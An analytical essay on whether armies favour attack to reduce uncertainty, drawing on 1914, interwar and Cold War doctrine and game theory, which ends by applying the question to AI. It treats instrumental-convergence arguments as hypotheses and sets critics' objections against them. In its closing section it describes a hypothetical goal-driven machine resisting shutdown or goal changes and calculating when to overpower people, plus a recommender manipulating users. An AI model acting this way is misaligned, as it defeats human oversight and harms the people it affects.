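In *1914 Revisited*, Scott Sagan (1986) argued that Posen and Snyder's mechanism explained little about 1914, though he based his warnings about preventive nuclear war partly on it in the 1990s. He held that the powers planned to attack because they had promised to protect allies. Russia could help Serbia only by attacking Austria-Hungary, France could help Russia only by attacking Germany, and Germany had to be able to attack Russia to protect Austria-Hungary. A purely defensive army can save its own country while its ally loses the war. Sagan's example was France in 1938 and 1939, when its defensive strategy left it unable to help its friends in eastern Europe and made it less safe.

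He also thought the German attack was a reasonable gamble. It came close to Paris and, in his view, failed largely because the younger Moltke defended Alsace-Lorraine with forces that the main advance needed. The opportunity depended on particular circumstances, such as the slow Russian mobilization and a chance to seize the railway junction at Liège. *The Outbreak of the First World War*, a study of the decisions in Berlin and Vienna, likewise treats the two offensives as partly a means of achieving political ambitions.

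The alliance argument works well for Danilov, who wanted to attack Germany to save France, but it is weaker for Germany. The Austrians complained that Schlieffen's plan gave them hardly any help against Russia, and an army planning mainly for its ally's sake would not have sent most of its men in the opposite direction. The argument also doesn't explain why the German staff rigged an exercise. Zuber, who disagrees with Sagan on most of this, gives another reason to doubt that the grand encirclement could have worked: he estimates that the march round Paris would have lasted until at least the 51st day, well after the troops should have been on their way to Russia.

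Sagan describes one way in which uncertainty pushed the German army towards a faster attack. Germany's political leaders hoped that Britain would stay neutral, but the army planned for British intervention and sped up its timetable so that fewer British troops could arrive in time to matter. It could not find out what Britain would do, so it tried to make Britain's decision less important. An army with no interests of its own might have done the same.

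### The methodical battle

Between the wars, the French army developed a defensive doctrine that left very little to chance, which officers called the methodical battle. Senior commanders controlled the fighting closely, and infantry and tanks advanced in short stages, stopping after each so that the artillery could catch up and prepare the next. Above all, the army wanted to avoid meeting the enemy unexpectedly on the move, where junior officers would have to improvise. France had drawn this lesson from the huge artillery battles of 1918, and it expected to stop a German invasion before considering an attack of its own.

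The political scientist Elizabeth Kier used this doctrine as evidence against Posen and Snyder. A tightly organized defence can make an army's own performance more predictable, so a wish for certainty does not have to lead to attack. Miller (2005), in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, summarizes her wider argument that defensive doctrines can also provide autonomy, money and prestige. On her account, doctrine depends on how officers see their profession and on who controls the army at home. The French left wanted a conscript army and the right wanted a professional one, each as protection against the other.

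The left largely won, and after 1928 French conscripts served for one year. Officers did not believe that such men could carry out an offensive. Officers before 1914 had thought much the same about short-service troops, but they had demanded an offensive doctrine to justify longer service. A general military preference for attack does not easily explain why the doctrine reversed while this belief stayed the same. Miller accepts Kier's account of France but doubts that it applies to the United States, where left and right had no comparable struggle for control of the army.

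Posen's own study of the period covered France, Britain and Germany. His organizational theory led him to expect an offensive French doctrine, but he found a defensive one. He explained this mainly by France's position. France was a weaker power that needed allies, above all Britain, so it benefited from a strategy that gained time and left part of the fighting to them. The theory did better at explaining why the French army kept using the methods of 1918 when no civilian made it change.

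Britain's air force believed in winning by bombing the enemy, as Posen expected. Civilian ministers, alarmed by German rearmament and the cost of bombers, moved money towards fighters in the late 1930s, which helped create the air defence that fought the Battle of Britain. Carter studies the same air force from 1918 to 1938 and gives a reason why airmen may favour attack even if they have no bias towards it. Defenders on the ground can dig in and wait, but Carter argues that defenders in the air have no such advantage of position or time.

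Carter's study also complicates Snyder's view that officers liked attack because they could plan it in detail. Carter recommends detailed offensive planning, along with a critical look at what the force can do, as protection against a cult of the offensive. He reasons that an air staff is more likely to discover that an attack won't work if it has to calculate how many bombers will reach which targets. The two views are compatible if detailed planning helps only officers who are prepared to accept that their plan would fail, which Schlieffen's staff was not.

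German doctrine was offensive, and Hitler's ambitions and his support for armoured forces did much to shape its final form. The army also still revered Schlieffen. Ehlert and colleagues describe how its chief of staff in the 1930s, Ludwig Beck, issued Schlieffen's eastern staff exercises as a teaching aid. But German officers did not expect a battle to follow a timetable. They learned from their 1933 field manual that situations in war change suddenly and that commanders can rarely foresee them, and under it junior officers had wide freedom to act on their own judgement. In May 1940 the Germans attacked the French army, which had tried harder to control the battle and was waiting behind its defences.

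### From Active Defense to AirLand Battle

The American army changed its main doctrine twice within a few years, which allows a comparison of a defensive version with an offensive one in the same organization. Both appeared in Field Manual 100-5, *Operations*, from which the army derives its more specialized manuals. General DePuy's 1976 edition, which soldiers called Active Defense, prescribed giving up ground to gain time. The 1982 edition, known as AirLand Battle, relied on manoeuvre and on striking deep behind the enemy's front.

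Critics of Active Defense complained that it neglected manoeuvre, concentrated too heavily on the first battle and left the initiative with the Soviet army, which would choose where to break through. The US Army's 1982 manual listed initiative as one of the army's four basic principles, along with depth, agility and synchronization.

Long (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Army Doctrine*, argues that the army adopted AirLand Battle because it preferred that doctrine. Long, an army major, finds that technology, the Soviet threat and national strategy had changed little since 1976, when the army adopted Active Defense, and that Active Defense had never been tried in combat. On his account, outside pressures had forced that defensive doctrine on the army, and in the early Reagan years the army was able to return to one that suited its own needs. Long expected a revision under way in 1991 to make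 the doctrine still more offensive, even though American policy in Europe now aimed to limit the offensive forces of both sides.

His thesis includes some evidence against the idea that officers favour attack because it brings the army more money. Active Defense, the defensive doctrine, had already justified the Abrams tank, the Bradley fighting vehicle, the Apache helicopter and a new rocket launcher. AirLand Battle, the offensive doctrine, used these and required more equipment, including new radios and long-range missiles, but the army had been able to justify large purchases without it. Long puts more weight on the preferences of the army's leaders, and notes that other analysts credited AirLand Battle with restoring an aggressive warrior spirit.

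The U.S. Army's move from Active Defense to AirLand Battle counts against the idea that a wish for certainty leads to offensive doctrine. *Learning to Win When Fighting Outnumbered* (Alessi-Friedlander 2016) traces the army's thinking about risk, defined as the effect of uncertainty on one's objectives. It associates the period that produced Active Defense with an attempt to crush uncertainty, and the period that produced AirLand Battle with a willingness to embrace it. Posen and Snyder's argument would lead one to expect the reverse, because AirLand Battle was the more offensive doctrine.

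Alessi-Friedlander traces the change to the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel on two fronts with new Soviet-supplied missiles that were deadly to tanks and aircraft. Israel survived and then won, he argues, through bold manoeuvre and a readiness to take risks. American officers who expected to fight a larger Soviet force studied the war closely. DePuy's circle mainly learned from it how lethal modern weapons had become and how well trained a smaller army would have to be, while those who wrote the 1982 manual gave more weight to the Israeli manoeuvres. If Alessi-Friedlander is right, AirLand Battle rested on a respectable military argument and not simply on taste, though the army also knew about the war when it wrote the earlier doctrine. He adds that the army never fully put the new attitude to risk into practice, because its culture and institutions differed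 from Israel's.

In this episode, officers wanted the initiative without wanting predictability. They hoped to make the Soviet army react to them, and were willing to know less about where their own units would be on the third day. They also wanted to attack as part of defending western Europe after a Soviet invasion.

Miller does find a wish to reduce uncertainty in the army's doctrine, but the uncertainty was about defence policy rather than the enemy or the battlefield. He studied changes in the manual across the twentieth century and tested Posen's balance of power theory against explanations based on organizational interest and military culture. Outside threats explained most changes up to the middle of the Cold War. He thinks that later, as governments gave the army more varied tasks, from nuclear war to peacekeeping, it used doctrine to protect itself from changes in defence policy.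 By writing a manual about large tank battles, the army told politicians what sort of war it was meant to fight. This is close to Waldersee's reason for dropping the eastern plan, and it makes armies look more like the public agencies that organization theorists first studied.

### Counting words and strategies

Case studies let researchers choose armies that fit their theory. Kimminau, an air force officer, tried to avoid this problem in his doctoral dissertation by using content analysis of American strategy texts from 1995 to 2000. He scored each text for offensiveness, uncertainty and use of history. The texts came from four areas, which he called analysis, organization, operations and planning. He then tested eight hypotheses about differences between civilians and officers, and between groups within each.

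Officers' texts were significantly more offensive overall, but the gap was large only in doctrine. In texts about national missile defence, civilians were more offensive. Officers were therefore more offensive about how to fight but not about whether to fight, which fits AirLand Battle. This counts against the expectation that officers are keener on starting wars, but it does not refute Sagan's evidence about American generals in the 1950s, because the United States of the late 1990s had no rival about to overtake it and officers had much less reason to think that waiting was dangerous.

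The scores for uncertainty are harder to interpret. Officers and civilians mentioned it about equally in texts on analysis and operations. In texts on doctrine, where officers were most clearly offensive, they expressed significantly more uncertainty than civilians did, while civilians expressed more on missile defence. Word counts do not distinguish authors who fear uncertainty from those who accept it or hope to impose it on the enemy. A supporter of Posen could still argue that people write about what worries them, and that officers preferred attack as a remedy. Kimminau proposes instead that groups admit more uncertainty on subjects where they feel competent or responsible, in which case the scores would reflect confidence more than fear.

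Kimminau also found differences within the military. The air force and navy resembled each other, as did the army and marines, and civilians working in defence fell between officers and other civilians. He thought that differences in material resources and social structure could explain his results at least as well as organizational culture. This variety is hard to reconcile with a theory that derives a single preference from the nature of military organization. His evidence also cannot settle how armies in general behave, because it consists of six years of texts from one very powerful country.

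In a 1999 article, Dan Reiter and Curtis Meek statistically analysed the strategies that states adopted between 1903 and 1994. They looked for the conditions under which a state chooses manoeuvre over attrition or punishment, and found that democracies were more likely to choose manoeuvre. Their study covers more than a few famous European armies, but manoeuvre is not the same as attack. The American army planned in 1982 to defend by manoeuvre, and several armies on the western front attacked by attrition.

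## Does attacking in fact make war more predictable?

An attacker usually knows more than the defender about how a war will begin. This advantage shrinks as the fighting goes on, and the attacker knows less about some things from the start. Whether attacking makes war more predictable depends on what is being predicted: the enemy's moves, the performance of one's own troops or the final result.

### What the initiative settles

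An attacker chooses the time and place of the first battle and the order in which its units will go in. It can call up reservists beforehand, stack shells beside the guns and wait for dry weather. If it has kept its plans secret, it also knows roughly what the enemy's troops will be doing when it attacks.

But the attacking army also faces the unfamiliar roads and lengthening supply lines of any invasion, and it can only guess how the enemy will respond.

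Countries outside the quarrel may also join in, and they are especially hard to plan for because their governments may not yet know what they will do. Six months before North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, gave a speech that left South Korea outside the area the United States planned to defend. In 1990 the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that her government had no position on Iraq's dispute with Kuwait. The United States went to war over both invasions. *Striking First* (Betts, 2003) describes these as failures of American deterrence. The invaders also failed to predict the American response, and listening carefully to Washington would have misled them.

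Attackers have often been wrong about the result too. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe list six invasions that were supposed to be quick but became years of attrition: the Japanese invasions of Korea in 1592 and China in 1937, the Austro-Hungarian invasion of Serbia in 1914, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the North Korean invasion of 1950 and the Iraqi invasion of Iran in 1980. The list doesn't show how common such failures are, because it includes only failures. In the paper's formal model, wars end faster and more decisively when conditions strongly favour the attacker, but Bressler, Trager and Dafoe warn that leaders have often overestimated how favourable conditions were.

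*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) examines 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997. The side that started the war won 73 per cent of the time in the 1800s but only 33 per cent after 1945. Lindley assumes that states start wars intending to win, and so counts each failure as a misjudgement. This may overcount misjudgements, because a leader who expects to lose next year may accept bad odds today. Lindley also finds that states starting preventive or preemptive wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked. Still, if starting a war made its result easy to foresee, leaders would presumably avoid most of the wars they were not going to win, yet after 1945 the states that started wars usually failed to win them.

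### Clausewitz's case for waiting

The classic argument against the premise comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought in the Napoleonic Wars. In *On War*, he sets aside numbers and courage, which help either side, and names three things that decide a battle: surprise, the ground, and attack from several directions. He argues that the ground helps only the defender, and that the other two mostly help the defender as well.

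His reasoning about surprise is the most relevant here, because surprise is supposed to be the attacker's great advantage. He argues that after the first blow, the attacker is surprised more often than the defender. The attacker can surprise the defender once, with the whole army. After that, its troops have to advance along roads and paths where the defender can watch them, while the defender's troops stay hidden until almost the last moment. The defender can then counterattack repeatedly with part of its force, at times and places of its choosing.

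Clausewitz contradicts the premise more directly in *The Offensive Battle*, a later chapter of the same book. He considers it a distinctive feature of attacking that the commander usually doesn't know where the enemy is, and calls this "groping about amongst things that are unknown". One of his examples is Jena in 1806, where Napoleon believed he was fighting the main Prussian army, which was about twenty kilometres away at Auerstedt, fighting one of his marshals. Napoleon still won, so an attacker can succeed despite great uncertainty about the enemy.

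An attacking army's own performance also becomes harder to predict as it advances. It has to find food from day to day, whereas a defender has usually stored supplies. According to Clausewitz's chapter on fortresses (Project Gutenberg edition), an invader must leave troops to surround each fortress it passes, perhaps twice as many as the garrison, and has fewer ways to retreat once it is past the line of fortresses. It loses more men to illness and fatigue, and needs others to guard conquered provinces. Unless the enemy gives in first, the attack reaches what Clausewitz called its culminating point, when the army has just enough strength left to defend itself. The army is then most vulnerable, because it has stopped somewhere it never prepared to defend.

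Biddle points out that Clausewitz expected both sides to attack at some stage and thought a defence with no counterattack was absurd. His claim that defence is the stronger form of war therefore amounts to saying that it is better to attack second than first. A defender who retreats into the interior can put off the main battle until reserves have arrived and the invader is tired.

This argument is about who is more likely to win. A general could accept it and still find defence less predictable, because a defender doesn't know when the attack will come. Clausewitz also had a particular kind of defence in mind, with concealed reserves and a prepared position. He admitted that most real defences were "poor makeshifts" run by worried commanders who expected the worst and went out to meet the attack halfway.

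Clausewitz also thought the advantage had shifted between attack and defence over time. In the 1600s an army needed so long to form up for battle that a defender already in position had a large advantage. Armies then learned to manoeuvre, which helped the attacker. Defenders responded by moving behind rivers and onto hills, but attackers learned to cross broken ground in separate columns and go round them. When defenders stretched their lines to prevent this, attackers massed at a few points and broke through. By his time, defenders had responded by keeping a hidden reserve. He thought people despised defence whenever an outdated form of it had just failed.

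His contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini reached the opposite conclusion from the same wars. Biddle quotes his view that for a single operation the offensive is "almost always advantageous", especially in strategy. Jomini thought the art of war was to throw most of one's army against a fraction of the enemy's at the decisive point, and the side that moves first can choose that point. Their views are partly compatible, since Jomini was writing about one operation and Clausewitz about how an attacker weakens over a whole campaign.

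Even a general who agrees with Clausewitz may have to attack. In the modern translation of *On War* on Perlego, defence has the passive purpose of keeping what one has, and attack has the positive purpose of conquest. An army ordered to take a province can't do it by waiting. Neither can an army that must relieve an ally, as Sagan argued about 1914. In such cases the army attacks because its mission requires it, and may have to accept more uncertainty to do so.

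### When moving second is better

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on each other, gives a more general way to state the disagreement. In some games, moving first helps a player because it commits that player to a choice. Suppose two armies both want a mountain pass, but each would rather give it up than fight over it. If one army digs in there first, the other does best to stay away. This works only if the second army can see the move and believes that the first will not withdraw.

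In other games the second mover gains because it knows what the first has done. On the three-road border described earlier, suppose the defender has one reserve division, which can stop an attack on any road if it gets there in time. If the defender has to place the division before the attack, it will guess right one time in three, but if it can wait until the enemy's columns appear and still reach any road in time, it will stop the attack every time. The value of waiting depends on good scouts, fast transport and not falling for a feint.

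The defender does not always move second. An army spread along a visible line of forts has already committed itself, so an attacker who studies the line and picks its weakest point is the one responding. This is roughly what happened to the long, thin lines that Clausewitz described. Defenders regained the second move by hiding their reserve.

A surprise attack gives up most of the value of commitment. An army must be seen at a mountain pass to scare a rival away from it, so an attacker who relies on secrecy cannot also count on the enemy giving way in advance.

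### When both sides fear a first strike

If both armies reason in the same way, any initiative one side takes surprises the other. If Blue adopts a plan to attack first, its staff knows more about how a war would begin, but Red's staff has a new reason to worry about a sudden attack. Red may adopt a similar plan in response, and then neither side can count on carrying out its own.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrated this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

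Some invented numbers show how fear can change the best choice. These are the values to Blue of the four possible outcomes, and Red's are the mirror image:

| | Red waits | Red strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue waits | 1 | 0 |
| Blue strikes | 0.7 | 0.35 |

Blue would rather have peace than even a successful surprise attack. Let q be the chance that Red strikes. Then:

Value of waiting = 1 − q

Value of striking = 0.7(1 − q) + 0.35q = 0.7 − 0.35q

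If q is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.70 and striking about 0.60, so Blue should wait. If q is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.40 and striking 0.49, so Blue should strike. The two are equal when q = 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46.

Blue has no budget to protect in this example and doesn't value certainty for its own sake. It strikes because striking gives the better expected result. As at the river crossing, that depends on how likely Blue thinks an attack is, and here it must think the chance is nearly even or higher.

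Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this kind of threshold the critical risk. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) used a simpler formula, in which a side that strikes gets the same result whatever the other side was about to do. With the numbers above, this formula gives a threshold of 0.30. Allowing for the chance that both sides strike at once makes attacking less attractive and raises the threshold to 0.46.

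Ellsberg used the idea to criticize a plan to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would be dangerous to the Soviet Union if the United States fired them first, but a Soviet first strike could destroy most of them. They would therefore do little to make a Soviet attack less attractive, but would make waiting and being hit much worse. Moscow would need less evidence that an American attack was coming before it preferred to strike. Submarines and hardened missile sites would have the opposite effect, because they could survive an attack without adding much to the American ability to strike first.

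Schelling asked whether two rational players' fear of each other could keep growing until they attacked. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, surprising the other is worth 0.5, attacking at the same moment is worth 0, and being surprised is worth −0.5. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness, error or a misjudged payoff, and assumed that both sides knew these chances.

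The fears took hold suddenly, at a threshold, rather than building up gradually. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, planning to wait is worth 0.64 and planning to attack is worth 0.40. Both sides see this and wait, so each side's chance of attacking stays at 20 per cent. If one side's chance rises above 50 per cent, the other should attack in self-defence. The first side foresees this and attacks too, so war goes from a limited risk to a certainty.

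That certainty doesn't extend to who wins. Schelling gives a simultaneous attack a value of 0 to represent an even chance of victory or defeat, which is the least predictable a two-way result can be.

The threshold is also easier to cross in a long rivalry. When Schelling let the players take turns, the overall chance of a mistaken attack grew with each turn. A 10 per cent chance at each turn comes to 52 per cent over seven turns, which is enough to make the other side attack at the first opportunity. This resembles the reasoning of officers who thought war with the Soviet Union had to come eventually.

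Schelling did find ways for fear to grow step by step. One is nervousness, as when the householder's shaking hand frightens the burglar. Another, which can affect even calm governments, is error in warning systems. A system can mistake bombers for seagulls or seagulls for bombers, and for a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that is more afraid of attack will usually accept more false alarms. This makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to loosen its own rules for launching. Depending on the numbers, the process either levels off or keeps escalating.

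Schelling showed that a country can gain by losing its ability to surprise, which goes against the usual military view of the initiative. Suppose Red has a 60 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. For Blue, attacking is worth 0.2 and waiting only 0.1. Red knows this and attacks too, and both end up with 0. If Blue could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth nothing to it and it would wait. Red, with less to fear, could wait as well. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared safe. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

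### Why preemptive wars are rare

If fear of surprise often led countries to start wars, history should contain many preemptive wars. In a 1995 article, Dan Reiter found only three in about a century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in 1967.

Betts thinks such wars are rare because governments can hardly ever be sure what the other side's preparations mean. A rival that calls up its reserves may be about to attack, or may be afraid of being attacked. On this view, most governments wait because starting a war is certain to bring losses, while the enemy might never have attacked.

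In the example above, though, Blue needed only a 46 per cent chance, not certainty. Reiter's finding fits the model better if leaders think that even a successful war is far worse than peace. If a surprise attack is worth 0.2 and a simultaneous one 0.1, the threshold rises to about 89 per cent. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains the rarity of such wars in a similar way, by comparing the advantage of striking first with the losses from fighting. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, are equally likely to win it, and would each lose 15 by fighting. If striking first raises a country's chance of winning to 60 per cent, it can expect 45 from a war, and both do better by splitting the prize evenly. If it raises the chance to 70 per cent, each can expect 55 from striking first, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much.

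How much a first strike helps depends on how easy conquest is. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, imagines a surprise attack that turns a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. That would be decisive if conquest required a 1.5-to-one advantage, but of little use if it required three to one. Van Evera believes that conquest is almost never easier than defence but that leaders have often thought it was, so he expects the belief in easy conquest to cause more trouble than the reality. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, suggested that easy conquest might make states careful, since a war could then end in total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers who argued that way.

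Reiter's three cases also differ a good deal. In 1967 Israel could match the Arab armies only by calling up its reserves, and could not keep them from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse. Waiting would therefore have hurt Israel even if nobody attacked. In the example, reducing the value of peace in this way from 1 to 0.8 would lower Blue's threshold from 0.46 to 0.22. In 1950 China feared that American troops would cross its border, though Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. Offensive doctrine clearly helped to produce the fear only in 1914, because the powers' plans depended on mobilizing quickly and attacking, and none could safely let a rival get ahead.

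The count of preemptive wars is weak evidence of how often armies prefer to attack, because an army with an offensive doctrine, like the American army under AirLand Battle, may never start a war. It also leaves out crises in which leaders nearly struck but held back. And three cases are too few to show that preemption will stay rare among countries with vulnerable nuclear forces, where a single preemptive attack would be disastrous.

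It also leaves out preventive wars, which Betts considers common, at least judging by the reasons attackers give. Lindley estimates that 29 per cent of major wars since 1816 were preventive or preemptive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on how one codes them. His data cannot separate the two, because he counts any war in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. But if Reiter is right that very few were preemptive, most of Lindley's cases must have been preventive. The leaders who started them would have worried mainly about losing a war some years later, and much less about a surprise attack within days.

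## Why would a goal-directed AI want a predictable environment?

The reasoning behind preventive war can also apply to machines. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It is not hostile to people, but they might switch it off or rewrite its goal, and then it would calculate fewer digits. He concluded that in many situations such a machine would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if it could, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal.

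Other writers have reached similar conclusions from click-through rates, information theory and decision theory. The uncertainty in these arguments is mostly about what other agents will do and what the final result will be, though in one of Bostrom's examples a machine is uncertain about its own work.

### Threats and doubts

Whether the pi machine has reason to attack depends on the odds. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that people will switch it off if it leaves them alone, and a 30 per cent chance that an attempt to overpower them would fail, in which case they would certainly switch it off. The machine does better to leave them alone. If it grows so strong that the chance of failure drops to 1 per cent, it does better to attack. Bostrom accepts this condition and expects such a machine to cooperate only as long as cooperation yields more digits.

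Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to keep acting when nobody threatens it. A machine with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips can't be completely sure that it made exactly 32, or that they all meet the specification. Bostrom argues that it therefore has a reason to keep checking, and to gather resources for more checks. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the batch contains a mistake, and each check finds and fixes nine mistakes out of ten. One check cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent and a second cuts it to 0.01 per cent, but no number of checks cuts it to zero.

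The checking goes on for ever only if it uses up nothing the machine cares about, as Bostrom acknowledges. If each check used up something worth 0.05 percentage points in the probability of success, the machine would stop after two checks. The machine in the example is also pursuing success, and this makes the outcome more certain only because success was already likely. A machine with a 10 per cent chance of making its paperclips would switch to a method with a 50 per cent chance, even though the result would then be harder to predict.

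Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might also build ever stronger defences around whatever it valued, because the resources for them would keep getting easier to obtain. His clearest cases involve a machine with no serious rivals. He says that if other powerful agents may exist, strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways that nobody fully understands. This makes his argument less secure when an AI has rivals, as an army always does.

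Critics have questioned whether an AI is likely to pursue something just because it would be useful. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. He also imagines a machine whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or develop new technology would delay the milk. A goal that lasts for centuries, like calculating pi, leaves much more time for threats to appear and for defences to become useful.

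Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to another premise Bostrom needs, that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Whether it does depends on what "promoting" a goal means. Sharadin considers two accounts from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and one on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that both undermine Bostrom's conclusion. This objection is compatible with the more modest claim that a machine has some reason to remove a particular threat when doing so is safe and takes few resources.

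### Users who are easier to predict

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more everyday example in his book *Human Compatible*. Social media companies typically use algorithms that choose what to show each user to get as many clicks as possible. Russell argued that such an algorithm does better by changing what people like than by just learning what they like, because it can make users more predictable and then show them things they will probably click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

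Ashton and Franklin (2022) quote Russell's remark that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximize its reward. They treat this as an observer effect, in which a system influences people's preferences as it learns them.

Suppose a user wants one of ten topics each day, all equally likely, and clicks only on that topic. The algorithm will guess right one day in ten. If it can get the user to want politics eight days out of ten, it can show politics every day and get eight times as many clicks. The entropy of the user's daily choice falls from 3.3 bits to about 1.4.

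But the algorithm gains from clicks, so predictability helps it only when it leads to more of them. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but produces no gain. A user who likes a different random seven of the ten topics each day is hard to predict in detail, but clicks on whatever appears seven times out of ten. An algorithm that could produce either this user or the original one would produce this one.

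Russell's argument also requires the algorithm to take account of later clicks. An algorithm that chooses whatever the user is most likely to click on now gains nothing from changing what the user will like later. It might still show a lot of extreme politics if that gets clicks today, and users might become more extreme and more predictable as a side effect. To support Russell's explanation, a researcher would have to show that the algorithm gave up some immediate clicks to make users more predictable later.

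Such evidence is hard to get. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it, because there is no agreed definition of manipulation or reliable way to measure it. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the systems in use manipulate people.

Russell's users also differ from an enemy in that they are not trying to be unpredictable, and most don't know that anyone is trying to change them. Influencing them is more like a business smoothing out demand than an army invading.

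### Utility as a short description

The AI researcher John Wentworth made a much more general argument in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021). He showed that maximizing expected utility is mathematically the same as minimizing the length of the world's description in a suitable code. If this meant that every goal-directed system tries to make the world simple or predictable, pursuing a goal would always involve reducing uncertainty.

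The argument uses the idea from information theory that an efficient code gives short descriptions to common things and long ones to rare things. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". In an ideal code, the length of a thing's description is the negative logarithm of that thing's probability, which is called surprise in machine learning.

Wentworth starts with any utility function u and builds a model M in which the better states of the world are the more probable ones. In a simple version:

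P(x | M) = 2^u(x) / Z

Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all possible states, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The length of the description of state x is then:

−log₂ P(x | M) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Since Z is the same for every state, each extra unit of utility shortens a state's description by one bit. An agent that maximizes average utility therefore also minimizes average description length. M represents the agent's goal, not its forecast of what will happen.

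Take a builder that values a finished house at 2, a half-built house at 1 and a pile of lumber at 0:

| State | Utility | Probability under M | Length of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 bits |
| Half-built house | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 bits |
| Pile of lumber | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits |

The builder has a cautious plan that is certain to produce a half-built house, and a bold plan with a 60 per cent chance of a finished house and a 40 per cent chance of a pile of lumber. The cautious plan has a utility of 1 and a description length of 1.81 bits. The bold plan has an expected utility of 1.2 and an average length of 1.61 bits, so the builder prefers it. But its result is much harder to predict, with an entropy of 0.97 bits compared with zero for the cautious plan.

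Wentworth splits the description length into the entropy of the result and a measure of how far the agent's actual prospects are from the model M. The agent tries to minimize the sum, so other things being equal it benefits from lower entropy, which at first seems to give it a motive for predictability. But it can still prefer a less predictable plan that is closer to the goal. The two parts are 0 and 1.81 bits for the cautious plan, and 0.97 and 0.64 bits for the bold plan, so the bold plan has the lower total (1.61 bits against 1.81) despite its higher entropy.

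Wentworth himself shows that one can remove the entropy part without changing any decision. Suppose an agent can settle some matter by tossing a coin or by rolling a die, which has more entropy. One can describe the world so that both the toss and the roll always happen, and the agent chooses only which of them counts. The entropy is then the same either way, so the decision depends only on closeness to the goal. If describing the world differently can remove a motive without changing any choice, it was not a separate motive. The result is a correct and sometimes useful way to redescribe any maximizer, but it doesn't show that maximizers want predictable surroundings.

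One exchange in the comments on Wentworth's post supports this reading. A commenter, Sonata Green, asked about an agent that wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, which would make the wall more complicated. Wentworth replied that the code should then give even longer descriptions to smooth walls. A very complicated thing can therefore have a "short" description in his sense if the agent wants it.

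Another commenter, localdeity, imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and an agent that dislikes a quarter of the world's possible states and likes the rest equally. Satisfying this agent narrows the world down by only about 0.4 bits. Wentworth considered this a strength of the theory, because such an agent is easy to satisfy and barely interferes with anyone else. On this account, an agent with undemanding goals would have little reason to control its surroundings.

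The link with predictability is stronger for an agent with complete control. As an anonymous commenter noted, an agent that could set the probability of every state of the world would put all of the probability on its favourite state, so the entropy would be zero. But that certainty would result from the agent getting exactly what it wanted, and with less control it might reasonably choose a gamble over a certain outcome.

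Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes living things as minimizing surprise, had already worked this out. A commenter confirmed that Wentworth's formula matches one of the two terms in Friston's formula. The other term rewards gaining information.

### Random desires

Gallow gives the most careful argument that predictability itself affects what a machine is likely to do. He asks what we should expect from a perfectly rational agent if we know nothing about its goals. He gives every possible history of the world a random number for how much the agent wants it. The numbers have the same average for every history, are as likely to fall above that average as equally far below it, and are independent of one another. For his main result, he also assumes that they all come from the same bell curve.

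In this setting, an act is a probability distribution over histories. Each history includes the act that led to it, so two different acts never lead to the same history. An agent can therefore care about what it does as well as how things turn out. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the magnitude of its distribution, which is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities:

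‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²)

An act certain to lead to one history has a magnitude of 1. If the act is equally likely to lead to either of two histories, its magnitude is √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71. With four equally likely histories, its magnitude is 0.5.

Magnitude matters because averages of random numbers vary less than single random numbers. The expected utility of the certain act is a single random number, which may be very high or very low. The expected utility of the coin toss is the average of two random numbers, and a high one often cancels a low one. An average of four numbers stays even closer to the middle. If utilities are drawn from a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is exactly proportional to the act's magnitude. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and acts with a wide spread have the highest more often.

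In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Acts with the magnitudes above give the same figures:

| Act | Magnitude | Chance of being the best |
|---|---|---|
| One certain history | 1 | 38% |
| Two equally likely histories | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four equally likely histories | 0.5 | 29% |

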